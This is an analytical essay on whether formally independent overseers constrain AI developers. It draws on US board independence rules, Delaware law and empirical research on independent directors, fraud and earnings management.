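# Does the formal independence of outside overseers constrain AI developers?

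## What independence means, and who oversees AI developers

Several companies that develop advanced AI systems have outsiders help oversee them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a safety committee on its board. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trust that elects directors, and other developers take advice from councils of experts. The companies call these bodies independent and present them to the public as a safeguard. The question is whether that independence constrains the companies, meaning that management makes different decisions because of it. An overseer can step in to change a decision, or managers can change it themselves because they expect the overseer to step in.

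Direct evidence about AI developers is limited because most of their overseers are only a few years old. For ordinary companies, finance and law scholars have plenty of evidence from decades of research, but they still disagree about whether independent directors reduce fraud and the manipulation of reported profits.

Regulators promised benefits from independent oversight well before AI developers did. In November 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, approved rules requiring most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on their boards. In the SEC's announcement (2003), its chairman, William Donaldson, predicted "significant benefits" for investors. Two decades later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) listed independent governance first among five safety measures that the company said it was adopting.

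### Managers, owners and the public

Shareholders elect a company's directors, and can remove or sue them. The directors choose the chief executive, set that person's pay and must approve major decisions, while managers run the business daily. *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes* (Kay and Vojtech, 2015) traces the reasoning behind this division to a problem that the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described in 1976. A manager who owns a small part of a company gets the whole benefit of a self-serving decision but bears only a small part of its cost. A chief executive with 2 percent of the shares who spends $1 million of company money on a private jet loses only $20,000. Someone has to watch for such decisions, and employees who owe their jobs to the chief executive are badly placed to do it. Outside directors appeal to reformers for this reason, and *When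 Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) calls them "the great hope of corporate governance reformers".

In explaining its own governance, Anthropic argues that AI creates a further gap, between a company's owners and everyone else. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with the company over the harms it imposes on them. The general public has no contract with the company, so it can't charge for harms such as pollution or, with AI, a threat to national security. Economists call these harms externalities. If an early release brings in revenue but raises the risk of a catastrophe, shareholders collect the revenue and the public bears most of the risk, so a manager who served the shareholders perfectly could still release too early.

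Corporate law's long-standing approach to conflicts between managers and owners includes a formal test of independence. AI developers have borrowed the word "independent" but apply it largely to the oversight of conflicts between owners and the public, which the test was not designed to address.

### The formal test

Formal independence means meeting a written standard, usually that a person has had no job, family or financial tie to the company within a set period. Independence in fact means being willing and able to decide against management's wishes, whether or not the person meets that standard. An independent director, in the usual legal sense, is a board member who is not an employee and meets the formal standard.

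In the United States the test has two layers. One comes from the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which Congress passed amid a wave of corrected accounts and fraud allegations. Section 301 requires every member of a company's audit committee, the group of directors that oversees its accounts and outside auditor, to be independent. Apart from fees for board work, a member may not accept "any consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from the company, however small, and may not be an "affiliated person" of it, a term that covers anyone who controls it. The section has no look-back period, so a director who gave up a consulting contract last month could satisfy it. Stock exchanges must refuse to list the shares of a company that does not comply.

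The stock exchanges wrote the other set of rules, which covers the whole board. After several large corporate failures, the SEC's chairman asked the exchanges in February 2002 to review their governance standards. The SEC approved new rules for the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq the following year (Federal Register, 2003). Both exchanges now required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on their boards. The NYSE also required the committees that nominate directors and set executive pay to consist only of independent directors.

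Under the current NYSE rules a board applies the test in two steps. It must first find that a director has "no material relationship" with the company. It must then check the director against a list of ties that rule out independence whatever the board thinks. Nasdaq adopted a similar list with different thresholds:

| Tie | NYSE, current text | Nasdaq, 2003 text |
|---|---|---|
| Job at the company | Employee within the last three years | Same |
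| Relative at the company | Executive officer within the last three years | Same |
| Pay from the company, other than director's fees | More than $120,000 in any twelve months of the last three years | More than $60,000 in the current or any of the past three fiscal years |
| Work for a customer or supplier | Current employee, if payments in any of the last three fiscal years exceeded $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater | Partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer, if payments in the current or any of the past three fiscal years exceeded $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater |
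| Work for the auditor | Current partner or employee, or anyone who worked on the company's audit within three years | Current partner, or anyone who worked on the company's audit within three years |
| Crossed pay committees | Executive of another firm whose pay committee included one of this company's executives, within three years | Same |

Most of these bars also apply, in some form, to the director's close relatives. The NYSE first proposed five-year periods, but shortened them to three after several commenters called five too long. Two other commenters wanted former chief executives barred permanently. Under the current rules, a chief executive who left three years ago can return as an independent director, and service as an interim chief executive does not count against a director.

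Some companies are exempt from part of the stock exchanges' independence rules. A controlled company, in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors, doesn't need a majority of independent directors or independent nominating and pay committees, but it still needs an independent audit committee. A company that has just gone public has a year to assemble its independent majority. The exchanges' rules don't apply to unlisted companies.

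Most large companies complied quickly. Duchin and colleagues found that the share of boards with an independent majority rose from about 76 percent in 2000 to 94 percent in 2005. Whether the companies also behaved better seems to depend on how easily outsiders could learn about the business.

### A supplier's employee and an old friend

Suppose a listed AI developer invites an engineer onto its board, and she works for a firm that sells it data-center equipment. The firm has revenue of $200 million a year, $5 million of it from the developer. That is more than 2 percent of the firm's revenue ($4 million), so she is not independent under the NYSE rules. This seems right, because her employer might lose the developer as a customer if she votes against management.

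Small changes in the facts reverse the result. If she resigns from the supplier the day before she joins the board, the bar does not apply, because the rule covers only a director's current employer. If she stays, but her employer is a cloud company with revenue of $100 billion, the threshold rises to $2 billion, and the developer could buy $1.5 billion of computing from it in a year without triggering the bar. Under Nasdaq's 2003 text, she would have passed even in the original case, because she is not an executive. The board would still have to find that she had no material relationship with the company, but that protection depends on the board's own judgment.

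Suppose a man shared a room with the chief executive at university, goes on holiday with him every summer and has never done business with the company. No item on the list applies to him. The broader finding is unlikely to disqualify him either, because it concerns relationships with the company. The NYSE's commentary gives commercial, industrial, banking, consulting, legal, accounting, charitable and familial relationships as examples. These examples are not exhaustive, so a scrupulous board could count friendship, but it is not required to.

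Commenters saw this gap at the time. According to the Federal Register, the pension manager TIAA-CREF asked that boards be required to weigh a director's relationships with senior management and other directors. The general test still has no such requirement. Another commenter worried that if only independent directors chose new directors, the directors "may be friends" and might not think independently of one another.

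Two further omissions matter particularly for AI companies. First, owning shares, even a great many, does not by itself disqualify a director, because the NYSE's concern is independence from management. A large stake is arguably a good thing for a director who guards shareholders' money, but it is a direct conflict of interest for one whose task is to protect the public from a profitable but dangerous release. Second, the NYSE does not count a company's gifts to a charity as payments under the supplier rule, even if a director runs the charity. The company must disclose gifts above a threshold, and the board must consider whether they matter. An AI developer that recruits overseers from research institutes and nonprofits could easily have ties of this kind.

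The formal test is still useful because it rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest, and outsiders can check much of it from public documents, which they can't do for a director's strength of character. But passing it shows only that certain ties are absent.

Before 2025, courts in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, decided case by case whether a director was disinterested in a disputed transaction (Skadden, *New Day, New Rules*, 2026). The state then changed its law. If the board of a listed company finds a director independent under the exchange's rules, a court must now presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party, even if a person with a stake in the deal put the director on the board. The state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the change in February 2026 (Sidley, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section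 144 Safe Harbor Amendments*, 2026). To overcome the presumption, a shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty*. The Chancery decision also extended the presumption to the stage at which a judge decides whether shareholders may sue on the company's behalf without first asking its board to.

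The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, had objected to the bill while it was pending. In a letter quoted in Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025), the council wrote that findings of independence under stock exchange rules generally rest on questionnaires that directors fill in themselves, and can miss conflicts that a director does not disclose. The objection is fair, because the formal test was always rough, and in Delaware it now also makes it harder for a shareholder to prove in court a conflict that the test missed.

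### The kinds of overseer

AI developers rely on four kinds of body, and the listing rules were written for only one of them. 

A board committee is a group of directors that the full board has assigned a particular task. The best-known example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. A trust that elects directors is outside the board and exerts influence through the people it chooses. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, elects a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees hold no equity in the company. An advisory council is a group of outside experts whose advice the company can ignore. A review panel examines a particular product, incident or decision and reports its findings, but it typically has no vote on what happens next.

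Trustees, advisers and panel members are not directors, so the exchanges' definition of independence does not apply to them, even at a listed company. When a developer calls such people independent, its own documents determine what the word means. That meaning can be stricter than the listing rules. Anthropic, for example, describes its trustees as "financially disinterested", a condition that the NYSE does not impose on directors. The meaning can also be much looser, so readers have to check each developer's documents.

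### Five questions for any overseer

Because the label settles so little, the same five questions are worth asking of every overseer, whatever its legal form.

1. Who appoints and removes them? An overseer whom the chief executive can replace has a reason to be agreeable. The NYSE's answer for listed companies is a nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors, although in a controlled company the holder of most of the votes can still choose the board.

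2. What ties do they have? This is the part that the formal test covers, and it covers it incompletely. Friendships, shareholdings, donations and former employers all belong in the answer.

3. What do they get to know? Congress took some care over this for audit committees. The outside auditor reports to the committee directly, employees can send it anonymous complaints about the accounts, and it can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. An overseer of AI safety who hears only what management chooses to present is in a much weaker position.

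4. What can they decide? An audit committee hires the auditor, sets its fee and settles its disputes with management. An advisory council may decide nothing at all. Between these lie powers to delay a release, to demand more tests or to replace directors, and each constrains different decisions.

5. Is there a recorded decision that they changed? The other questions concern what an overseer could do. This one concerns results, and it is the hardest to answer.

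A veto can change a company's decisions without anyone using it. Suppose Company A's safety committee will not accept a model until the company has tested whether it helps people make biological weapons. Managers know this, so they delay the launch by six weeks to finish the test, and the committee then approves the model. Company B's committee approves whatever it receives, so managers submit a model without the test. The minutes of both committees show an approval and no veto, although only Company A's committee changed a decision.

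Finance scholars can partly get around this by comparing large numbers of companies. When the new rules arrived, some boards already met them and others had to change. Duchin and colleagues classified 36 percent of the companies in their sample as falling short in 2000. If companies that had to bring in outsiders then start to perform differently from the rest, the outsiders are a likely cause, whether or not they ever voted anything down. There are far too few AI developers for such a comparison, so the remaining evidence is about particular decisions: a postponed release, a condition attached to an approval, a plan that managers withdrew, or internal messages that come out in a lawsuit.

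The absence of such evidence is a weak sign that overseers have made no difference. A developer that wants credit for its overseers has good reason to publish any case in which they did, so several years without one should lower confidence that there was any. But the developer also has reasons to keep quiet, since describing what the committee stopped would mean admitting what management had planned.

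## The case that independent outsiders restrain managers

Scholars who believe that independent directors restrain managers base much of their argument on comparisons of boards in accounting fraud cases. Unlike a quietly postponed product launch, fraud leaves a public record when regulators bring cases, so researchers can look up who was on the board before it began. These scholars also have a theory of why a part-time outsider would risk an argument with the chief executive.

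### Why an outsider would object

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided a business decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and checking how it went. They called proposing and carrying out decision management, and approving and checking decision control. They argued that where managers bear little of the financial cost of their decisions, one group should manage decisions and another should control them. For example, a chief executive might propose and run an acquisition, while the board decides whether to approve it and later judges whether it paid off.

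Fama and Jensen thought it natural for managers to be the most influential directors, because managers know the business best. They even thought it natural for managers to nominate the outsiders, provided the company's internal controls worked well. They gave outsiders the narrower job of settling disagreements among managers and handling matters in which managers have an obvious personal interest, such as executive pay and the search for a new chief executive.

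Fama and Jensen argued that reputation gives outside directors a reason not to side with the managers who nominated them. Most outside directors have senior jobs elsewhere, usually at another company, and use their board seats to show that they are good at overseeing decisions. Suppose a director earns $50,000 a year from a board seat and $2 million from running another firm. Going along with a dishonest chief executive might protect the $50,000, but a scandal could put the $2 million at risk. The threat of a lawsuit probably adds little deterrence. *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (Klein, 2000) notes that state indemnification laws make outside directors unlikely to pay for misstatements that were not fraudulent.

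The theory also depends on someone outside the company to expose a failing board. For a listed company, Fama and Jensen gave this role to the takeover market, in which a rival can buy the shares and replace the board and managers. Nobody can buy a nonprofit this way, so they expected its board to need stronger protection. They observed that nonprofit boards generally have few or no voting insiders, often choose their own new members, and consist mainly of substantial donors who serve without pay.

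Fama and Jensen reasoned from which organizations survive and did not measure whether outsiders reduced misconduct. Large companies, professional partnerships, mutual funds and charities all have some kind of board at the top, so boards presumably control managers at an acceptable cost. This is a reasonable argument for having a board, but it is weak evidence of how many outsiders a board needs or whether a formal test picks the right ones.

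Regulators had meanwhile come to favor outsiders because of accounting scandals. In 1987 the Treadway Commission, a national inquiry into fraudulent financial reporting, recommended audit committees made up of independent directors. In 1998 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, warned about earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make profit look better or smoother than the business warrants. An expert committee sponsored by the stock exchanges then called the audit committee "the ultimate monitor" of financial reporting. In December 1999 the NYSE and Nasdaq told large listed companies to have at least three audit committee members, all free of relationships that might interfere with their independence, although a board could make an exception for one. Klein pointed out that the regulators were assuming a link between such committees and honest accounts that no study had explicitly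 tested.

### Boards before a fraud

For his doctoral thesis, *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between Corporate Governance and Management Fraud*, Beasley (1994) compared the boards of 75 listed US companies whose managers had allegedly committed fraud with the boards of companies that had no reported fraud. He found 67 of the fraud cases in the SEC's enforcement releases and the rest in the index of a financial newspaper. Most of the alleged frauds involved falsified accounts, and a few involved stolen assets. He paired each company with another of similar size on the same stock exchange, in the same or a related industry. For the comparison, he generally used documents from the year before the fraud began.

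| Average across companies | 75 fraud companies | 75 matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who were not employees | 50.4% | 64.7% |
| Shares held by those outside directors | 5.4% | 12.0% |
| Years those outside directors had served | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| Shares held by managers on the board | 30.3% | 21.3% |
| Chair was also chief executive or president | 85.3% | 73.3% |
| Audit committee met at least once that year | 26.7% | 56.0% |

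The boards had six or seven members on average, so the gap in the first row amounts to about one extra outsider. The companies were also small. Half of those with a fraud had assets of about $11 million or less, and 62 of the 75 traded on Nasdaq. One more outsider may matter a good deal at a company that small, where a founder might otherwise fill the board with colleagues, but may matter much less at a company with thousands of employees.

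The design can't show how much an extra outside director reduces the risk of fraud, because Beasley chose 75 companies with fraud and 75 without, regardless of how common fraud actually is. The sample also includes only detected frauds. If outside directors help to expose fraud, companies with many of them would appear in the fraud group more often, and the comparison would understate how much fraud they prevent.

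The main finding held when Beasley adjusted for other differences between the companies. *An empirical analysis of the relation between the board of director composition* (Beasley, 1996), the published article, reported that the companies without fraud had significantly higher percentages of outside directors, and that merely having an audit committee made no significant difference. The thesis had counted only committees that met at least once during the year, and these were significantly more common at the companies without fraud. About 41 percent of the fraud companies had a committee, but only 27 percent had one that met, so roughly a third of their committees did not meet that year. A rule that only required a committee to exist would not have ensured that it met.

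Two other results in the article don't fit parts of the theory well. The first is that the companies without fraud had significantly more "grey" directors, as well as more independent ones. Grey directors are not employees but have some other tie to the company, such as a family relationship or a consulting contract. The formal test of independence exists largely to separate them from independent directors. If both groups are more common at honest companies, what matters may be having directors whose main job is elsewhere, whether or not they would pass the test.

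The second awkward result concerns reputation. Beasley took outside directors' seats on other boards as a sign of their quality, and predicted that directors at the fraud companies would hold fewer. After adjusting for other factors, he found instead that fraud was less likely where the outsiders had fewer seats elsewhere. Directors with many seats may simply have less time for each. Klein cited a later working paper by Susan Parker that found no significant relation between outside directors' other seats and overstated earnings. So Beasley's data support the prediction that outside directors are associated with less fraud, but not the reason Fama and Jensen gave for it. Outsiders at the honest companies also had larger shareholdings, which suggests that they were motivated by having more of their own money at stake.

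*Board Composition and Corporate Fraud* (Uzun, Szewczyk and Varma, 2004) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, matching 133 US companies accused of fraud between 1978 and 2001 with 133 companies of similar size in the same industries. The accused companies had lower percentages of outside directors and of independent directors, whom the researchers defined as having no business or personal ties to the company. Their audit, pay and nominating committees were also less independent, according to the business magazine CFO. In contrast to Beasley's article, the accused companies were also less likely to have an audit committee.

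The same comparison found no significant difference between the two groups in board size, the number of meetings, the chief executive's years in office or whether the chief executive also chaired the board, all features that reformers often care about. Companies with a pay committee were more likely to face an accusation, although the likelihood fell as the committee's members had fewer ties to the company and its executives. Uzun and colleagues concluded that their findings supported the audit committee requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the exchanges' tighter definitions of independence. The findings do give those rules some support, but the study measured who sat on boards that companies had chosen before the rules existed.

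### Measuring manipulation short of fraud

Fraud cases are rare and extreme. Many more companies manage their earnings within the law, and no regulator lists them. Researchers therefore estimate earnings management from company accounts, starting with the difference between profit and cash flow.

If a company delivers goods in December and the customer pays in February, accountants count the sale in December's profit although no cash has arrived. They also spread the cost of a machine over the years of its use, so profit falls in years when the company pays nothing for it. Accruals are the sum of such adjustments, and researchers usually calculate them as profit minus the cash from operations. Most accruals are routine, but managers have some room for judgment, such as when they estimate how many customers will never pay, and they can use it to shift profit from one year to another.

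The accounting scholar Jennifer Jones proposed a way to separate the routine part in 1991. Her model predicts a company's accruals from its sales growth and its equipment:

**expected accruals ÷ A = a × (1 ÷ A) + b × (change in sales ÷ A) + c × (property, plant and equipment ÷ A)**

A is the company's total assets at the end of the previous year. Dividing by it makes large and small companies comparable. In the version Klein relied on, the researcher finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the companies in each industry and year. The number *b* should be positive because growing companies usually have more unpaid bills from customers, and *c* should be negative because equipment loses value. Discretionary accruals, which some researchers call abnormal accruals, are actual accruals minus expected accruals.

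Take an invented company with $1,000 million in assets, $500 million in equipment and sales that grew by $200 million. Klein's estimates averaged about 0.03 for *b* and –0.08 for *c*, with *a* close enough to zero to ignore. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Expected accruals are 0.03 × 0.20 – 0.08 × 0.50 = –0.034 of assets, or –$34 million.
2. The company reports a profit of $80 million and operating cash flow of $90 million, so its actual accruals are –$10 million.
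3. Discretionary accruals are –$10 million – (–$34 million) = $24 million.

A researcher would conclude that $24 million of the company's $80 million profit came from something other than cash or normal business activity. This could be manipulation, but it could also be legitimate. If the company won a large hospital chain as a customer in November, and the chain takes 90 days to pay, an extra $24 million in unpaid bills would produce the same result. A merger or an unusually bad year could also distort the figure. The measure can miss manipulation as well. If most companies in an industry inflate their profits in the same way, the inflated accruals become the norm against which the researcher judges each company.

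Klein warned that any test of earnings management is also a test of the model behind it. In her own sample, no company had total accruals larger than 41 percent of its assets, yet the model estimated one company's discretionary accruals at more than five times its assets. The prediction for that company must have been wildly wrong. Her statistical method reduced the weight of such extremes, but the estimates for other companies presumably contained a good deal of smaller error. Random error makes a real effect harder to detect. The problem is more serious if the kinds of companies with larger errors, such as fast-growing ones, also tend to have fewer independent directors.

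Klein applied the model to 687 observations of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, from 1992 and 1993. She ignored whether the discretionary accruals were positive or negative, because managers sometimes want profit to look smaller. For example, executives who plan to buy the company benefit from a lower price.

In the 2000 draft, companies whose audit committees had an independent majority had discretionary accruals about a third smaller than other companies', after adjustments for size, debt, past losses and other factors. Making the whole committee independent, as the exchanges had just required, had no detectable further benefit. Klein attributed this to the fact that a majority decides what a committee does. But her result depended heavily on the threshold she chose. In simpler tests without the adjustments, thresholds of 40 and 60 percent produced no significant relation.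 If independent members matter because they win votes, a committee 60 percent independent should do at least as well as one barely above half, so chance may have played some part.

Discretionary accruals were also larger where the chief executive sat on the pay committee or the board had no pay committee. They were much smaller where an outside director with at least 5 percent of the shares sat on the audit committee, but only about a dozen observations had such a director. As in Beasley's study, large shareholdings by outside directors were associated with better behavior.

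The draft found no significant effect of whole-board independence after the adjustments. The published version, Klein (2002), reported a significant effect of board independence as well as an effect of audit committee independence. Both were strongest where independent directors were in the minority. The audit committee result is more consistent because it appears in both versions.

Later researchers have not always found this effect. *Corporate Boards, Audit Committees, and Earnings Management* (2010) compared companies before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, using three measures of earnings management, including discretionary accruals adjusted for company performance. Earnings management did not vary with the composition of the board or the audit committee, although it did vary with the committee's size, activity and members' tenure. There was also no evidence that overall earnings management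 declined after the Act. These findings are a serious problem for the view that the composition rules themselves made accounts more honest.

### Pooling the studies

A single study can't settle much when results are this mixed. *Board Independence and Corporate Misconduct* (Neville, Byron, Post and colleagues, 2019) combined 135 studies from more than 20 countries in a meta-analysis, a statistical method for averaging findings. Its broad definition of misconduct covered accounting fraud, regulatory breaches, price-fixing and even legal conduct that people considered morally wrong, according to Lehigh University's *First Global Meta-Analysis of Board Independence*.

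Companies with more independent boards generally had less misconduct. The strength of the relation depended on whether the independence was in the whole board, in the audit committee or in having someone other than the chief executive as chair. The relation was also stronger in countries with less corruption. Corinne Post, one of the researchers, wrote that the power of independent boards "wanes considerably" where people accept corruption as a normal part of business. An outside director presumably needs regulators, courts and journalists who will take a complaint seriously.

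The meta-analysis is the best single piece of evidence for this view, because the overall pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one sample or one accounting measure. But combining 135 studies can't remove a bias that most of them share, such as the one that would arise if honest companies tend to choose independent boards.

More recent studies have also produced contrary results. *Internal governance mechanisms and corporate misconduct* examined 2,844 listed US companies from 2007 to 2019 and found that those with more independent directors had more violations, while those with well-functioning audit committees had fewer. *Board Composition and Corporate Fraud in Japan* (Takaoka and Ono, 2024) found that fraud was more likely at companies with a larger share of "lifetime" directors, which fits the case for outsiders. But neither external nor internal directors from parent firms were effective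 in preventing fraud.

The American result has at least three possible explanations. By 2007 nearly all large listed companies had an independent majority, so the study mostly compared independent boards with even more independent ones, and Klein had found no benefit at that end of the range. Companies may also add independent directors when they are already in trouble with regulators, or such directors may bring more violations to light. I find the first explanation the most natural, given Klein's results, but the data do not rule out the others. If companies' choices about when to add independent directors produced the American result, such choices could also have produced the opposite pattern in Beasley's data.

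### Whether honest companies choose independent boards

The main objection to all of this evidence is what economists call endogeneity, which here means that a chief executive's honesty may affect how many outsiders the company has. An honest chief executive has little to fear from outsiders and may recruit them to reassure investors, while one who plans to cheat has good reason to keep them away. Companies with more outsiders would then have less fraud even if the outsiders never stopped any.

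Researchers have tried to reduce the effect of other differences between companies by comparing similar ones. Beasley matched companies on size, industry and stock exchange, and Klein adjusted for features that she had found to influence who sits on audit committees, including size and past losses. Neither could adjust for the chief executive's honesty, which matters most here. Beasley used documents from before the frauds came to light, so the scandals can't explain why those companies had fewer outside directors, but a chief executive could still have arranged a friendly board in advance.

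The best reply in this literature comes from changes within companies. In Klein's published study, abnormal accruals rose sharply when the board or audit committee became less independent. A company's permanent traits, such as its industry, can't explain the rise because they didn't change. But other things may have changed along with the board. A new chief executive might replace several directors and adopt more aggressive accounting in the same year, or a sudden drop in sales could lead outside directors to leave and give managers a reason to hide the losses.

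The objection is also weaker in some forms than in others. A founder who intends to invent sales might fill the board with relatives. That choice would explain the link between the board and the fraud, but it makes sense only if outsiders would have been an obstacle. A struggling company that keeps poor records, can't attract outside directors and is desperate to meet a bank's loan conditions would also have few outsiders and dubious accounts, but adding three independent directors might change nothing. Researchers couldn't tell from correlations which kind of company is more common, so later studies examined rules that forced companies to change their boards.

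## The case that formal independence is mostly a label

Skeptics doubt that rules about who may sit on a board change much, because chief executives have other ways to influence directors. Their main theoretical argument comes from a 1998 model by the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach, which explains why companies end up with the boards they have and why comparing boards across companies can mislead researchers.

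### How success weakens a board

Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, describe the model as a sequence of decisions:

1. A chief executive runs the company for a first period. The other directors see the results and revise their opinion of the chief executive's ability.
2. The directors can hire a replacement. Alternatively, they can keep the chief executive and bargain over future pay and who sits on the board.
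3. The board decides whether to investigate the chief executive's ability further, which takes time and effort. A more independent board is more likely to do it.
4. If the investigation turns up bad news, the board can still replace the chief executive.
5. The company earns its final profit, which is higher on average under an abler chief executive.

The investigation in step 3 can only increase the chief executive's risk of dismissal, so any chief executive who wants to keep the job would prefer a less independent board. A chief executive with poor results lacks the bargaining power to ask for this, but one with excellent results is hard to replace and can demand both more money and friendlier directors.

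In the model, the board gives way on independence more readily than on pay. The directors think their current level of independence is about right, so a small reduction costs the company very little, while every extra dollar of pay costs a dollar. Suppose a reduction of *d* percentage points costs the company $1,000 × *d*², and the chief executive would accept $20,000 less in pay for each point. The first point costs the company $1,000 and saves it $20,000. The tenth still costs only $19,000, but the eleventh would cost $21,000. The board would therefore give up ten points, at a total cost of $100,000, to avoid paying an extra $200,000.

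Boards are therefore least independent under the most powerful chief executives. In the model, it is reasonable for directors to accept this to keep a talented manager. But they judge talent by results, so a chief executive who had been lucky, or who had falsified the accounts, could presumably negotiate a less independent board too.

The model also undermines simple comparisons of companies. Suppose independent directors had no effect on profit. Talented chief executives would still earn high profits and obtain less independent boards, while struggling companies would have more independent ones. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that independent directors reduce profit. Adams and colleagues illustrate a broader version of the problem with two imaginary companies, one of which has a larger board and weaker results. If each company has already chosen the board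 that best suits its circumstances, the weaker one would do even worse if it shrank its board to match the other's.

Real boards change in the direction the model predicts, but only slightly. *CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019) followed US companies from 1918 to 2011, with more than 87,000 yearly observations. Independence rose when a new chief executive arrived and fell over that person's tenure, especially after good results. The average fall was only 0.14 percentage points a year, so a ten-member board would take about 70 years to lose one independent director. A company's early board predicted the board's independence decades later far better than the chief executive's tenure did.

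This weakly supports the model, although the measure was crude. Graham and colleagues counted directors as independent if they had never been officers of the company and did not share the chief executive's surname. The figure would not change if a chief executive replaced a stern outsider with a sympathetic one or an old friend.

Two of their other findings give the skeptics more support. After the exchanges began to require independent majorities, the link between tenure and independence disappeared, but chief executives became more likely to become board chair as their tenure grew. This suggests that when rules closed off one way to loosen oversight, chief executives used another. The researchers also found that share prices did about 3 percent better when a powerful chief executive, such as a founder or someone with a long tenure, died in office than when a less powerful one did. Investors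 apparently thought that some powerful chief executives had stayed too long, which a board is supposed to prevent.

### Studies that find no effect

*The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) studied 934 of the largest US companies, using board data from early 1991 and financial results from 1985 to 1995. It measured independence as the percentage of independent directors minus the percentage of insiders, so a ten-member board with six independent directors, three insiders and one grey director would score 30. Companies with higher scores did not perform better. Less profitable companies tended to add independent directors, as the bargaining model predicts, but the study found no evidence that this helped them.

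If bad results lead companies to add independent directors, researchers have to separate the effect of the directors from the effect of whatever went wrong earlier. Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012), in *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, attempted this with data on 6,000 companies from 1991 to 2003. In simplified form, their model is:

**performance = a × past performance + b × board structure + c × other features + the company's permanent traits + chance**

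Most earlier studies estimated the board's effect on company performance without accounting for past performance. When Wintoki and colleagues did the same, independence appeared to reduce performance when they compared companies with each other, but to improve it when they compared each company with itself over time. When they added past performance to the comparison between companies, the estimated effects of independence and board size both shrank by more than 90 percent, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

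Comparing a company before and after a board change can show an effect that the change didn't cause. Suppose a company earns $10 million, then $2 million in an unlucky year, then adds two independent directors and earns $10 million again. Its profit averaged $6 million without them and was $10 million with them, so they appear to have added $4 million, although profit would have recovered anyway. Klein's 2002 finding that abnormal accruals rose when a company's board became less independent could contain a similar error, if companies change their boards in response to earlier accounts.

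Wintoki and colleagues addressed this with a dynamic panel estimator. The estimate is based partly on changes from one year to the next, which removes the effect of a company's permanent traits. It also relies on a prediction of the company's current board from its board and results several years earlier. This assumes that, once the model includes recent performance, events from long ago can affect this year's profit only through the board and the other features in the model. With this method, they found no significant relation between performance and any aspect of board structure.

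The study acknowledges that a changing factor missing from the model, such as a new strategy, could affect both the board and profit. It also acknowledges that old data may predict current boards too poorly to reveal a modest effect. In simulations, the standard checks could miss a bias of up to about 25 percent in the estimate. The study is strong evidence that the earlier findings were fragile, but weaker evidence that the true effect is zero.

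Profit is also a poor measure of honesty. *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2003) examined 159 US companies that restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001, meaning they corrected figures they had already published. It matched each with a company of similar market value in the same industry that had not restated.

| | 159 companies that restated | 159 matched companies |
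|---|---|---|
| Independent directors on the board (median) | About 71% | About 71% |
| Independent members of the audit committee (average) | About 94% | About 94% |
| Companies whose board had an independent director with an accounting or finance background | 18% | 44% |
| Companies with the chief financial officer on the audit committee | 2% | 10% |

Independence made no detectable difference to restatements, but financial expertise made a large one. After adjustments for size and past performance, the probability of a restatement was 0.30 lower at companies with a financially expert independent director. The sample was chosen so that half the companies had restated, so the reduction among listed companies generally would be much smaller. The last row counts against the formal test, which bars a company's own finance chief from its audit committee. The difference in that row lost its statistical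 significance after further adjustments, but there was no sign that finance chiefs did any harm there. Agrawal and Chadha's published 2005 article also reported more restatements where the chief executive belonged to the founding family.

The study does not show that independence is worthless. The experts were themselves independent, and an expert who reported to the chief executive might have been less useful. Most boards in both groups already had a large independent majority, which may be enough. A vigilant board may also prompt a company to correct its accounts, and Agrawal and Chadha could attribute only 40 of the 159 restatements to regulators or outside auditors.

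One explanation for such results is that the formal test is too lax. In *Independent Non-Executive Directors and Earnings Management in the UK*, Mulgrew and Forker (2006) applied a stricter test to British software and engineering companies. They counted a director as independent only if the company described the director that way and the director had none of 28 disqualifying ties. They compared the companies whose accounts had the most warning signs of manipulation, such as customers' unpaid bills growing faster than sales, with those that had the fewest. The independence of the board and audit committee made no significant difference. Companies whose chief executive was also the founder had more warning signs. The sample was small, though, and the checklist was still not a good test for friendship, because only three of the 28 ties were personal.

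Collin, Ponomareva and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Directors in Sweden and Their Influence on Earnings*, studied 148 Swedish listed companies in 2017 and found no general tendency for independent directors to reduce earnings management. They suggested that some directors may even favor it, because a seat on the board of a profitable company helps them get other seats. Concern for reputation, which Fama and Jensen had expected to make outside directors more vigilant, could make them less vigilant if investors notice high profits more easily than careful oversight.

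### The wrong people and the same people

A test of independence can also exclude directors who would have done no harm. *Affiliated Directors* (Klein, 1998) looked at S&P 500 board members who had business or family ties to their company. Companies generally seemed to appoint them for their expertise or connections, and most showed no sign of being controlled by the chief executive. Relatives of the chief executive were the exception, since they sat mostly on boards where the chief executive had a lot of control over nominations. The formal test rightly excludes relatives, but it also excludes the company's outside lawyer, who may know more about its problems than any other outsider.

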